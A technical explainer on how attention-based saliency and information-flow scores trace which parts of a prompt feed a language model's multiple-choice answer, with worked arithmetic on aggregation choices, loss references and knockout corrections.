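# Attention-based saliency and information-flow scores: tracing how parts of a prompt feed a language model's answer

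## What has to happen for a model to answer from a text?

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Given a passage and a question, it often produces the right answer, but the answer alone does not show which sentences of the passage it came from. Attention-based saliency scores are one way to try to find out. They multiply how much each piece of the prompt draws on each earlier piece (attention) by how sensitive the model's error is to that attention (a gradient). Researchers average these products over stretches of the prompt and interpret the averages as a flow of information, for example from the decisive sentence to the answer option the model chose.

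The main dispute about the method is whether that interpretation is right, and the dispute is hard to follow without some idea of what happens between prompt and answer. One small prompt is enough to show this process. It is adapted from a worked example that Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave to the models they tested in *METER*, a benchmark of questions about cause and effect.

> Context: Last month the city library shut two hours early. Its reading-room lights had flickered for days. Officials wrote in a bulletin that the electrical system was faulty. Some residents blamed budget cuts.
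>
> Question: Why did the library shut early last month?
>
> A. The city published a bulletin.
> B. The electrical system was faulty.
> C. Shutting early made the lights flicker.
> D. Budget cuts reduced money for culture.
> E. The lights flickered in the evenings.
>
> Answer:

The right answer is B. Options A and E mention details from the passage that did not cause the library to close, C reverses cause and effect, and D gives the residents' guess instead of the officials' explanation.

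### From the prompt to a letter

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In METER's simplest questions, the passage averages 229 tokens, the question 19, and each of the five options 18, so a whole prompt is roughly 340 tokens. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a vector (a long list of numbers) learned in training.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Llama-3.2-3B and 36 in Qwen3-8B. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a layer as making two additions to the vector at each position:

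vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total at a position is called its residual stream. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time, and only attention moves information between tokens. People tracing how a passage affects an answer therefore tend to start with attention.

Attention takes place in separate units, the heads, of which each layer has several. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the token's current vector by a learned matrix. The match between the query of the reading token and the key of a source token sets how much the reader takes from the source, and the value is what it takes. For reading token i and source token j, the attention weight is

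a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d), summed over all m ≤ i

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights of one reading token therefore sum to one. Suppose that the word "faulty" in option B could read from only three tokens, and that the matches came to 2, 1 and 0. The attention weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head would add up the three value vectors in those proportions, and a further learned matrix would carry the result back into the residual stream.

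Each connection of this kind is an attention link. The weights of one head form a square grid called the attention matrix, with a row for every reading token and a column for every source. Nearly half of the matrix is zero because the sum above stops at i, a restriction called the causal mask, so a token reads only itself and earlier tokens. Even with the mask, a prompt of 340 tokens has more than 50,000 links in every head of every layer, far too many to inspect one by one.

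At the top of the stack, the answer comes from a single position, the last one in the prompt. The model multiplies the vector there by an "unembedding" matrix and gets a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. For multiple-choice questions, Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, keep only the logits of the option letters and convert them into probabilities. With five options:

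P(B) = exp(logit of B) / Σ exp(logit of each letter from A to E)

If the logits for A to E were 1, 4, 0, 2 and 1, B would get a probability of 0.80 and D a probability of 0.11.

The model has to choose between the option texts but answer with a letter. Matching the chosen text to its letter is called symbol binding in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) and elsewhere. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found signs that the choice and the binding happen at different places in the prompt. They trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. Just after the last option, a classifier could already predict which option the model would choose, but the letter could be predicted only near the answer position, in later layers. When the researchers reshuffled the letters and left the option texts in place, the early signal stayed with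 the text. Their prompts had no separate passage, so the result does not show where evidence from a passage comes in, but it does suggest that the options are a sensible place to look.

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model did. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a reference answer. With the probabilities above, the loss is 0.23 if the reference answer is B and 2.23 if it is D.

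The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when one quantity inside the model changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the gradient with respect to one attention weight is −0.5, raising that weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.005. This estimate is accurate for small changes but may be far off for large ones, such as setting the weight to zero. A link's saliency score is its attention weight multiplied by the gradient with respect to that weight.

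### The five segments

There are too many individual links to read, so Li and colleagues grouped the tokens into segments. They sampled 500 questions and marked by hand the part of each passage that a reader needs to answer the question. In the library prompt, that part is most naturally the sentence about the electrical system, though an annotator could argue for including the flickering lights.

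| Segment | In the library prompt | What its tokens can read, besides earlier tokens of the same segment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence (E) | The sentence about the faulty electrical system | The non-evidence before it |
| Non-evidence (N) | The rest of the passage | Evidence, but only from the last sentence, about budget cuts |
| Question (Q) | "Why did the library shut early last month?" | The whole passage |
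| Selected option (O) | Option B, if the model answers B | The passage, the question and option A |
| Target position (T) | The colon after "Answer" | Everything |

The selected option, O, is the one the model chose, right or wrong. If the model answers D, O is the text about budget cuts.

The right-hand column implies that the model processes the evidence without any information about the question, because the passage comes first. The model therefore has to match the evidence to the question and the options at later tokens, which attend back to the passage.

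Ok and Lee measured how much this matters by changing the order of the passage and the answer options. Across 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families, average accuracy on four reading tests was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last. When the passage comes last, the option tokens cannot attend to it, and only the closing words of the prompt can combine the two. Flan-T5, an older design whose encoder attends in both directions, lost only 2.3 points. Gemini 3 Flash lost 11.8 points, so the effect is not limited to small open models, but most of that loss disappeared when it reasoned step by step before answering.

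Ok and Lee also kept the passage first but blocked attention from the options to the passage, a method called attention knockout. Accuracy fell to 42.5%, lower than when the passage came last, even though the options can't attend directly to the passage in either case. The intervention itself therefore probably caused some of the drop, since the models were never trained with these links missing. The order experiment is cleaner evidence that the options need to attend to the passage.

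### Attended, influential and supporting text

The text a model attended to, the text that changed its answer and the text that supports the answer are often the same, but not always. The cases where they differ determine how useful a saliency score is.

Attended text is text that received large attention weights. A large weight doesn't always mean a large effect, because what a token passes on also depends on its value vector. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B (2024) went to the marker that opens every text. A token that draws this much attention regardless of its content is called an attention sink. In one head the paper examined in the smaller Gemma 7B, the opening marker had the smallest value vector, so the head added very little when it attended to the marker.

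Attention can also shift without changing the answer. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. One attention layer put 0.83 of its weight on the right entry. When the researchers switched off the block of layers just before it, that weight dropped to 0.06. Accuracy stayed at 100% because higher attention layers recovered the answer, though the model's margin in favour of the right word fell by about half. Someone looking only at that one layer would have expected a wrong answer.

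Text is influential if removing it would change the answer. The direct test, called leave-one-out, is to delete one sentence, run the model again and compare the results. If the probability of B falls from 0.80 to 0.35 without the sentence about the electrical system, that sentence has an effect of 0.45. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to measure a sentence's effect. This measure can miss a sentence whose content appears twice, because the model can still use the remaining copy.

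Supporting text gives a reader good reason to accept the answer. Whether it does so depends on the passage and the answer, not on the model. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative sources, which support a statement, from contributive sources, which helped to cause it. Many later papers use these terms. In that paper the contributive sources were training data. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction to the prompt in *ContextCite*, and noted that a misread sentence is contributive without being corroborative. If the model answers D because of the remark about residents, that remark is contributive but is still poor support for the answer.

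In the opposite case, the text supports the model's answer but didn't influence it. This is harder to spot because nothing looks wrong. A model could choose B just because electrical faults often close buildings. To try to keep such questions out of METER, Li and colleagues retained a cause and its effect only if three strong models, shown the two events without the passage, all denied a causal link. Models can still guess from the options. Without the passage, Ok and Lee's models scored around 54% on questions where random guessing gives 25%, about the same as they did with the passage last. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the text.

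In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often systems that retrieve and cite passages answer from memory instead. They took a value, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that repeated the original value must have remembered it. Across six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models from 2024, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test. The rate depends on how implausible the false value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the year moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. An automatic check of whether the passages support the claim did no better than chance at distinguishing remembered claims from read ones.

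A model's citation can change even when its answer stays the same. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. When they pasted four words of its answer into the summary of a Batman cartoon episode, the model cited that summary instead. With Qwen2.5-7B, text planted this way drew between 9% and 15% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on web pages. The test shows that matching words can change which passage a model cites, but it doesn't identify the passage the answer came from.

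### Who needs to know, and what they need to see

Whether to look for influential or supporting text depends on the purpose. A developer asking why a model answered D wants the influential text, and so does someone checking whether an answer is grounded in the supplied document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used influence to trim irrelevant material from prompts and to find planted text that was steering a model. Cheng and colleagues want supporting text, including when the model answered incorrectly. A citation in law or medicine should point to text that is both influential and supporting, since readers take it as the reason for the answer and use it to check the answer.

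A deletion test such as leave-one-out needs only the probability of the answer, while a saliency score requires attention weights and gradients, which the makers of closed models do not expose. Li and colleagues could test GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on their questions, but they could trace information flow only in open models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B).

Open weights no longer guarantee attention matrices in every layer. Qwen3-1.7B has attention in all 28 of its layers, but its successor family, Qwen3.5, replaces three of every four attention layers with recurrent ones, which compress everything read so far into a state of fixed size. *dQwen3.5* (2026) lists 8 attention layers and 24 recurrent ones in Qwen3.5-9B, and *TokenGate* (2026) reports that the recurrent layers have no attention weights. Attention-based scores therefore cannot be computed for those 24 layers.

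## How is the saliency of one attention link computed?

The score that Li and colleagues used in METER comes from an earlier study with a different question. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, wanted to know how GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, picks up a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt. For every layer and every pair of tokens they computed

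I(i, j) = | Σ a(i, j) × ∂L/∂a(i, j) |, summed over all heads in the layer

where L is the loss and a(i, j), as before, is the weight with which token i reads from token j in one head. In matrix form this is |Σ_h A ⊙ ∂L/∂A|, where ⊙ means multiplying two matrices entry by entry.

The first version of the paper and Li and colleagues' paper both print the formula with Aᵀ ∂L/∂A in place of the entry-by-entry product. Read literally, this is a matrix product, whose entry for tokens i and j is the sum, over every reading token k, of the weight k gives to i times the gradient for k's link to j. That sum doesn't describe the link between i and j, and it would usually be nonzero even where the causal mask rules the link out. Both papers describe the score as the importance of the flow from token j to token i, so the intended formula must be the entry-by-entry product. The transpose was probably left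 over from an older formula for whole heads, where it is correct.

### From pixels to heads to links

Using gradients this way is older than language models. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of a photograph by their influence on an image classifier. They started from a linear classifier, which scores a class by a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how important it is. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it near any particular image (a first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the gradients of the class score with respect to the pixels. They defined a pixel's saliency as the absolute value of its gradient, and computed the values for the whole image in one backward pass through the network.

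A gradient on its own measures sensitivity. An attention weight of 0.001 can have a large gradient, but removing that link may change very little because there was hardly anything to remove. The multiplication by the weight itself comes from Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, who asked which attention heads a trained model could do without. They multiplied each head's output by a switch ξ, which is 1 in normal use and 0 when the head is off. The derivative of the loss at ξ = 1 gives the rate at which the loss changes as the head begins to fade, and by the chain rule it equals

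∂L/∂ξ = (head's output) · ∂L/∂(head's output)

This is an inner product of two vectors, hence the transpose. Michel and colleagues took its absolute value and averaged it over many examples. By removing the lowest-scoring heads first, they could prune up to 20% of a translation model's heads and 40% of the heads in BERT, an early language model, without a noticeable loss in performance.

The saliency score of a link is the derivative of L with respect to a switch ξ that multiplies only that link's attention weight, a(i, j). At ξ = 1, this derivative is a(i, j) × ∂L/∂a(i, j). The signed products of all the links in a head sum to the inner product for the whole head. Link scores are useful because they can show differences that head scores hide. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) points out that two heads with very different attention patterns can get similar head scores if their outputs are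 comparable.

### What the product measures

Write u(j) for the value vector of token j after the matrix that carries a head's result into the residual stream (its projected value vector). The head's output at token i is then

output(i) = Σ a(i, j) u(j), summed over all sources j

The loss depends on a(i, j) only through this sum. Let g(i) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention output at token i. By the chain rule,

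∂L/∂a(i, j) = u(j) · g(i)

and so

a(i, j) × ∂L/∂a(i, j) = [a(i, j) u(j)] · g(i)

The bracketed term is the message that token i receives from token j through this head. The vector g(i) shows how small changes at token i would affect the loss through all later computation, including the feed-forward blocks, the later layers, and any later tokens that attend to i.

Suppose the projected value vector is (2, 1), the attention weight is 0.5 and g(i) is (−0.5, 0.2). The message is then (1, 0.5), and its dot product with g(i) is −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4. Deleting the message subtracts (1, 0.5) from the output at token i, which raises the loss by about 0.4. A negative product therefore means that the link was lowering the loss and so helping the reference answer, while a positive product means the opposite.

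The main advantage of this score over attention weights alone is that it takes the value vector into account. An attention sink with a tiny value vector gets a score near zero, however large its weight. The score also depends on the message's direction. A large message at right angles to g(i) scores zero, because a small step in that direction leaves the loss unchanged.

The estimate is still only first-order. If a later layer would compensate for the missing message, as in Zeng and colleagues' word-pair experiment, the gradient includes that compensation only to the extent that it already occurs for very small changes.

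### Deleting a message and blocking a link

A second problem arises whatever the size of the change. The attention weights of one reading token sum to one. Deleting a message means setting its weight to zero after the softmax (the step that turns matches into weights). The other weights stay the same, so the total falls below one. The product estimates the effect of this deletion.

Researchers usually block a link by setting the match between the two tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes the weight zero, just as setting it to zero directly would, but the remaining weights grow so that they sum to one. The token loses one message and the others get stronger. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues describe setting entries of the attention matrix to zero, while Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, block the match before the softmax.

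WISH, published in November 2026, is a method for showing which parts of an image led a model to produce a particular word. It includes a formula for the effect of blocking. Take one head and one reading token, with weights a(j) and gradients G(j). If R is the set of sources to block, every remaining weight gets divided by 1 − Σ a(j), with the sum taken over R. Multiplying each change in weight by its gradient and collecting terms gives

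estimated fall in the loss = Σ a(j) × (G(j) − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ a(j)), both sums over R

where Ḡ = Σ a(k) G(k), summed over all sources k, is the average gradient of the row, weighted by attention. (Wahba and colleagues estimate the fall in a word's logit, but the algebra is the same for a loss.) Subtracting Ḡ, which they call centring the gradient, accounts for the weight that moves to other tokens. The denominator accounts for how much those tokens grow.

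Take a head with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) on three tokens and loss gradients (−1.0, 0.5, 2.0). The plain products are −0.6, 0.15 and 0.2, so deleting the message from token 1 should raise the loss by 0.6. For blocking, the average gradient is −0.6 + 0.15 + 0.2 = −0.25, and the formula gives

0.6 × (−1.0 + 0.25) / (1 − 0.6) = −1.125

The estimated rise in the loss is 1.125, nearly twice as much. We can check this by blocking token 1, which changes the weights to (0, 0.75, 0.25) and raises the weighted sum of the gradients by 1.125, from −0.25 to 0.875.

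The correction can also change the order of the tokens. Token 3 ranks above token 2 by the plain product (0.2 against 0.15), but below it by the blocking formula, because blocking token 2 lowers the loss by an estimated 0.32, compared with 0.25 for token 3.

Saliency and the effect of blocking differ most for attention sinks. Suppose a token gives 0.8 of its weight to a sink with an empty value vector and 0.2 to a token whose gradient is −1. The plain product for the sink is zero, and deleting its message has no effect. But blocking the sink moves all the weight to the other token, which lowers the linear estimate of the loss by 0.8. A researcher who ranked links by saliency and then tested them by blocking would find a large effect from a link that scored zero.

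The plain product can also change when the model's answers do not. Adding the same vector to every value vector in a head shifts the head's output by a constant, because the weights sum to one. Subtracting that constant elsewhere leaves a model that computes exactly the same answers, but the gradients in each row have all shifted by a common amount. If they rise by 1 in the example above, the plain products become 0, 0.45 and 0.3, and token 1 drops from first place to last. The centred gradients stay the same, because Ḡ shifts by the same amount.

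The denominator matters most when one token has nearly all the weight. Wahba and colleagues show that a(j) × (G(j) − Ḡ) is also the gradient with respect to the match before the softmax. If one of two tokens has a weight of 0.99, this gradient is only about 1% of the difference between their two gradients, because a small change in the match barely changes the weight. Blocking the link moves all of that weight to the other token, and dividing the gradient by 0.01 scales it to the size of that effect.

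This formula accounts exactly for the redistribution of weight, so its only approximation is the linear one. Wahba and colleagues found that it ranked heads almost exactly as real blocking did, at least when they measured the effect in the head's own layer. The correction hardly changes the score of a link with a small weight in a row whose average gradient is close to zero. It is needed when the scores are meant to predict the result of a knockout that rescales the weights.

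### Adding up the heads

Each layer has several heads, so each link has one product per head. Wang and colleagues add these products and then take the absolute value of the sum. The formula in the first version of their paper, and in METER, takes the absolute value in each head before adding, which can give the opposite result.

Add a second head to the example, with weights (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and gradients (1.2, −0.5, 0).

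| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, weight × gradient | −0.60 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Head 2, weight × gradient | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Sum over heads, then absolute value | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Absolute value, then sum over heads | 1.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Estimated change in loss if both heads are blocked | +0.33 | +0.28 | −0.21 |

Summing over the heads first ranks token 3 highest and gives token 1 a score of zero. Taking absolute values first reverses the ranking. Both orders are valid. The first estimates the effect of removing a token's message from all heads at once, and for token 1 the help in one head cancels the harm in the other. The second measures how much the separate heads use the token, whether it helps or harms.

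The last row shows the sum of the blocking formula's results for each head. Token 1 ranks first again, because the cancellation was exact only for the plain products. With these numbers, the published formula would rank the tokens in the opposite order from knocking out the whole layer.

Wang and colleagues report in a footnote that both orders gave similar results in their experiments. This suggests that the order matters little for their own conclusions, which rest on averages over many links and 1,000 test examples per dataset. It is weaker evidence for a single link in a single prompt, where cancellations are not averaged out. A paper that reports saliency scores should therefore state which order its code uses, since the printed formula may not make this clear.

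The same choice arises when combining examples. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value "crucial" because otherwise examples with strongly positive and strongly negative contributions would cancel out. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) multiplies each head's output by its gradient, sums over a whole batch, and only then takes the absolute value, so examples within a batch can still cancel out.

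### What the absolute value hides

Without the sign, a link that supported the reference answer looks the same as one that opposed it. In the library prompt, the remark about budget cuts probably makes D more likely and B less likely. If B is the reference answer, the remark's links could have large positive products, while the links of the sentence about the electrical system could have large negative ones. Without signs, both sentences get high scores. A high score for the link from the evidence to the chosen option could even mean that the model chose the option despite the evidence.

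Opposing contributions aren't rare. When Michel and colleagues switched off the 96 self-attention heads in their translation model's encoder one at a time, only 8 made a statistically significant difference, and switching off 4 of those improved the translations.

The sign also makes the score easy to test. If the product is −0.4, deleting the message should raise the loss, and an experiment can check whether it does. Without the sign, we could predict only that the loss will change. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) keeps the sign for this reason, because removing the heads with large positive contributions to the answer should hurt the answer most.

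If scores keep their signs, positive and negative ones can cancel when summed, which the absolute value was meant to prevent. Wahba and colleagues avoid this by summing only the scores of image tokens that support the word. A head with strong support on an object and strong opposition on the background then keeps a high score. For links in a text, reporting the positive and negative sums separately would also avoid the cancellation.

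### Which answer should the loss refer to?

A saliency score explains one quantity. For multiple-choice questions, most studies use the cross-entropy loss, but a researcher must also choose the reference answer for that loss. The scores concern why the model answered as it did if the reference is the answer the model chose, and what helped or hindered it in getting the question right if the reference is the correct answer. These references differ only when the model is wrong, so the choice affects any comparison between right and wrong predictions. The METER appendix that defines the score specifies the cross-entropy loss but not the reference answer.

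The choice affects the size of the scores too. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is the probability of that answer, minus one if it is the reference. In the library example, where B had a probability of 0.80 and D of 0.11, the derivatives for the five letters are

- with B as the reference: 0.04, −0.20, 0.01, 0.11, 0.04
- with D as the reference: 0.04, 0.80, 0.01, −0.89, 0.04

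Every gradient further down in the model is computed from one of these lists, and the second list is about five times as large overall. So if the model picks B when D is correct, a score based on the correct answer will tend to be several times as large as one based on the chosen answer, for the same prompt and internal computation. If the loss is always based on the correct answer, wrong predictions will tend to have larger raw scores than right ones, simply because the loss is steeper for them.

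By contrast, the gradient shrinks when the model is confident in the reference answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* derives a gradient whose main part contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of that answer. As p approaches one, the gradient approaches zero, no matter how much the evidence contributed to the answer.

An example with two possible answers, B and D, shows how misleading this can be. Suppose B leads D by 7 in the logits, which gives B a probability of 0.999, and a single link supplies the whole lead. Removing that link would lower the probability to 0.5 and raise the loss by 0.69. The first-order estimate of the rise is 0.006, less than a hundredth of the actual rise, so the link gets a saliency score near zero even though it decided the answer.

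Using logits directly avoids this. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score instead of the probability because a probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. The drawback in multiple-choice questions is that a link that raises the logits of all five letters equally, perhaps because it helps the model predict that a letter comes next, gets credit for B without favouring B over the other letters.

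Contrasting two answers removes that shared part. The quantity to explain becomes the logit of B minus the logit of D, which also equals the loss for D minus the loss for B. In the library example, that is 4 − 2 = 2, or 2.23 − 0.23. Its derivative is 1 with respect to B's logit, −1 with respect to D's and zero with respect to the others, however confident the model is. In the example with a lead of 7, a link that adds 7 to this difference scores the full 7. When the model answers wrongly, the natural contrast is between the option it chose and the correct one.

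Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, computed both plain and contrastive scores, following Yin and Neubig. They scored input tokens rather than attention links, but the same change to the loss works for both. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, computed a contrast without gradients. They fed a model the correct answer and then its own wrong answers, and subtracted the attention weights under the wrong answers from those under the correct one. This discounts positions that receive attention whatever the answer is. But for a one-letter answer, they read the attention after the letter was fed in, so the weights describe how the model processes a given answer rather than how it arrived at one.

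For a free-text answer such as "The electrical system was faulty", the usual loss is the average over the answer's tokens. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) it is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t of the answer, given the prompt and the answer up to t), summed over all T tokens

The average weights all tokens equally, although some carry much more of the answer than others. "Faulty" probably depends on the passage, while "was" depends mostly on the words just before it. Some of the saliency will also fall on links between the answer's own tokens, since each one can attend to the earlier ones. If only one word matters, the researcher can compute the loss on that word alone. Wu and colleagues, for example, computed their scores with respect to the token of the final answer.

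Training code normally computes the loss at every position, including the prompt. If a researcher forgets to exclude the prompt positions, the scores will mostly reflect how the model predicts the wording of the passage and the question.

### Why some links in the last layer must score zero

When the loss is computed only at the target position, some links have zero saliency regardless of the prompt. One example is a last-layer link through which a token in option B attends to the evidence. This link adds information to the residual stream only at that token's position, and the remaining steps, the feed-forward block and the unembedding, process each position separately. The information can change the model's prediction of the next word in option B, but it can't reach the colon after "Answer", where the loss is computed.

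In the notation used above, g(i) is zero for every token i except the target, so

∂L/∂a(i, j) = u(j) · 0 = 0

In the last layer, every link that ends anywhere other than the target position gets a saliency score of zero. This holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained model. So when Li and colleagues average the scores over segments, the last-layer values from evidence, non-evidence and question to the selected option must all be zero. The value from the selected option to the target can still be large.

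The effect extends more weakly to the layers below. In the second-to-last layer, a message to option B can affect the loss only if the colon attends to option B in the last layer. One layer further down, the information has two layers left in which to reach the colon, and more routes to it. A message that arrives at the colon itself doesn't have to be moved again, because it stays in the residual stream up to the unembedding.

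Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both report that links into the target position dominate in the deep layers, and they interpret this as a stage in which the model collects its answer. Part of that dominance arises because the loss is computed only at the target position. The architecture guarantees only in the last layer that links into other positions score zero. In the layers below, how quickly the scores of those links fade depends on what the model learned.

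Knockouts can help separate the two. When Li and colleagues blocked the evidence-to-option links in Qwen3-4B from layer 25 onward, accuracy didn't change. Blocking the links in the last layer could not have changed it, but blocking them in the layers just before could have. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that these links affect the answer only before layer 25.

If the loss covers several answer tokens, gradients enter at every position where the model predicts one of them, so links into those positions can have nonzero scores in the last layer. Links that end inside the passage or the options still get zero in that layer.

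### Running the computation

In practice, the calculation takes four steps:

1. Run the prompt through the model once and keep the attention matrix of every head.
2. Compute the loss, or another quantity such as a difference between two logits, at the target position.
3. Run one backward pass to get the gradient for every attention weight.
4. Multiply the two matrices entry by entry in each head, add up the heads, and take the absolute value.

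The model's parameters stay fixed throughout. The method uses gradients because one forward and one backward pass are enough to compute the saliency of every link. Testing each link by deleting it would take about 67 million forward passes for a 340-token prompt in Qwen3-8B, which has 32 heads per layer.

Memory use grows fastest. For the same prompt and model, the attention matrices hold about 133 million numbers, or 266 megabytes at two bytes each, and their gradients take up the same amount. Both grow with the square of the prompt's length. At 10,000 tokens, the matrices alone would need about 230 gigabytes. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention avoid storing these matrices, so a researcher has to switch to a slower version that stores them.

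By the chain rule, the gradient for a link is u(j) · g(i), so an implementation can save memory by keeping only the value vectors and the gradients at the attention outputs, and rebuilding the scores for one layer, or one block of tokens, at a time.

The corrected formula for blocking needs almost no extra computation because it uses the same weights and gradients. WISH needs one backward pass per layer because it measures a word's logit separately in each layer. But Wahba and colleagues found that exact knockouts, one per head, took 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as WISH for a single word and 10.7 to 12.7 times as long in batches of 1,024 words.

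## How are link scores combined into a score between two segments?

After the heads have been added up, a prompt of 340 tokens still has 57,630 links from one token to an earlier one in every layer. A segment score reduces a whole block of these links to one number. For a source segment X and a reading segment Y in one layer,

S(X→Y) = Σ I(i, j) / (|X| × |Y|), summed over all tokens i in Y and all tokens j in X

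where I(i, j) is the saliency score of the link and |X| is the number of tokens in X. The segment score is therefore the mean over all pairs of one token from each segment. If the evidence and the option each had two tokens, and the four links between them scored 0.006, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.001, S(E→O) would be 0.003.

Wang and colleagues divided the links into three groups: those from earlier words to the label words of the worked examples, those from the label words to the target position, and all others. Li and colleagues adapted this to reading-comprehension questions and used five groups. The counts below use METER's average lengths and assume 30 tokens of evidence.

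| Score | Links it averages over | Number of links |
|---|---|---|
| S(E→O) | From the evidence to the selected option | 540 |
| S(N→O) | From the non-evidence to the selected option | 3,582 |
| S(Q→O) | From the question to the selected option | 342 |
| S(O→T) | From the selected option to the target position | 18 |
| S(rest) | All other links | 53,148 |

The rest contains 92% of the links. (The counts leave out each token's link to itself, which one of METER's two printed definitions of the rest includes.)

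### Where a segment begins and ends

A researcher has to decide which words count as evidence, and marking too many can lower the mean evidence score substantially. Suppose ten decisive tokens have a mean link score of 0.004 and the rest of the passage has a mean of 0.001. If the researcher marks the whole 25-token sentence containing them, the evidence score falls to 0.0022. Marking too few tokens has less effect. If five of the ten are wrongly included in 200 tokens of non-evidence, the non-evidence score rises only from 0.001 to about 0.0011.

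This can distort comparisons between kinds of question. One sentence answers "Why did the library shut early?", but METER also includes questions about what would have happened under different conditions, and an annotator might mark three sentences as evidence for one of those. The longer span would tend to lower the evidence score even if the model used the decisive words in the same way. Li and colleagues report how well annotators agreed when they edited and filtered the benchmark's questions (Fleiss's kappas of 0.71 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement), but not how well they agreed on the evidence spans.

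Prompts also contain template tokens, such as "Question", the option letters, colons and line breaks. Li and colleagues define O as the option the model chose, but this definition doesn't specify whether the segment includes the letter in front of the option. The letter could matter a lot because the model has to output it. If the link from the letter to the target scored 0.05 and the links from the other 17 tokens scored 0.001 each, S(O→T) would be 0.0037 with the letter and 0.001 without it. The tokens just after the last option may matter too, because Wong and colleagues' classifiers could first predict the model's choice there. Any information that flows from those tokens to the target counts towards the rest.

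Attention sinks mainly distort scores that use attention weights alone. Suppose an option token gives 0.80 of its weight to the opening marker, 0.04 to ten tokens of evidence and 0.10 to 200 tokens of non-evidence. The mean weight is 0.004 for evidence and 0.0005 for non-evidence, a ratio of 8 to 1. If the researcher counts the opening marker as part of the passage, the mean for non-evidence rises to 0.0045, higher than the mean for evidence. Saliency scores are less affected, because a sink with a tiny value vector scores close to zero. METER's prompts also open with an instruction to pick one choice, so their first token lies outside the passage.

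### Mean or sum

A prompt might have 10 evidence tokens, 200 non-evidence tokens and 20 tokens in the selected option, with the same mean link scores as before.

| | Evidence to option | Non-evidence to option | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 200 | 4,000 | |
| Mean score | 0.004 | 0.001 | 4 to 1 for evidence |
| Summed score | 0.8 | 4.0 | 5 to 1 for non-evidence |

The mean measures whether a token of evidence typically matters more to the option than another token of the passage, so it is better for checking whether the model picks out the decisive sentence. The sum measures how much each part of the passage contributes to the option in total. It is better for estimating the effect of removing the other 200 tokens, because first-order estimates for separate messages add up, provided the scores are signed. A sum of absolute values gives only an upper limit on the estimated change.

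A third measure divides the evidence's share of the summed score by its share of the passage's tokens. Here the evidence contributes 0.8 of the total score of 4.8, or 16.7%, and makes up 4.8% of the tokens. Its score is therefore 3.5 times what it would be if every token scored equally.

The mean divides by the number of links, but it still depends on passage length. The attention weights of a reading token sum to one, so a longer passage can receive the same total attention but less per token. If the non-evidence grew to 400 tokens and its sum stayed at 4.0, its mean would halve. The evidence would then lead by 8 to 1, although it had not changed.

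The sum has the opposite weakness, because small scores add up in a long passage. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025) tested seven popular methods for scoring input tokens in a setup based on "needle in a haystack" tests, and found that they consistently gave non-trivial importance to irrelevant text. If link scores behave the same way, a long enough passage will have a high sum even if the model didn't need it.

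### Plotting or averaging the layers

The definition gives one score per layer. Wang et al. and Li et al. both plot these scores from the first layer to the last, and Li et al. also average them over all layers for their tables.

An average across layers is easier to compare but doesn't show in which layers the links matter. In a 36-layer model, a score of 0.012 in three layers and zero elsewhere has the same average as a score of 0.001 in every layer. Averaging raw scores also gives the most weight to the layers with the largest gradients, which may not be the ones that matter most to the comparison.

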